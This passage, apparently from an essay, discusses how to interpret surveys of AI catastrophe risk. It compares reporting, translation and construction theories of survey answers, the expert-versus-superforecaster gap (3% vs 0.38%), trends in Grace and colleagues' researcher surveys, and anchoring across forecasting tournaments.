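If people construct their answers, the survey designer is partly responsible for the result. Slovic quotes a recommendation that designers work as architects rather than archaeologists, helping people reason their way to a defensible answer instead of searching for one that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect and average numbers, but they praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons. On either account,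 a forecast made after months of written argument deserves more attention than one typed in a few seconds, although the tournament's months of argument left its experts and superforecasters as far apart as before.

### Which conclusions hold under each theory

| Conclusion | Reporting | Translation | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group believes that the risk is about 5% | Roughly, after averaging several wordings | No | No |
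| One group is more worried than another that answered in the same format | Yes | Yes, if both use the scale alike | Yes, in the sense that different things come to mind |
| A group is more worried than it was, under identical wording | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but the news may have changed more than anyone's opinion |
| People think AI is a greater risk than nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Only for that way of asking |

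Under all three theories, the gap between the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% reflects some difference between the groups, because both answered the same question on the same scale. But it doesn't necessarily mean the experts think the risk is eight times as large. If both groups were translating feelings into numbers, the experts were clearly more worried, though the ratio depends on how each group uses small percentages.

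Changes in answers to identically worded questions are useful for the same reason. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The priority question doesn't use a probability scale, so it is good evidence that researchers' attitudes shifted. If respondents construct their answers when asked, the shift could still come from what they had been reading.

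Even when the wording stays the same, other conditions can change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians could anchor forecasts in the next one, especially when participants earn rewards for predicting one another's answers. Forecasts might then converge without any new evidence about AI. A later panel with results near 0.38% and 3% would look like a successful replication, even if its members were only repeating figures they already knew.
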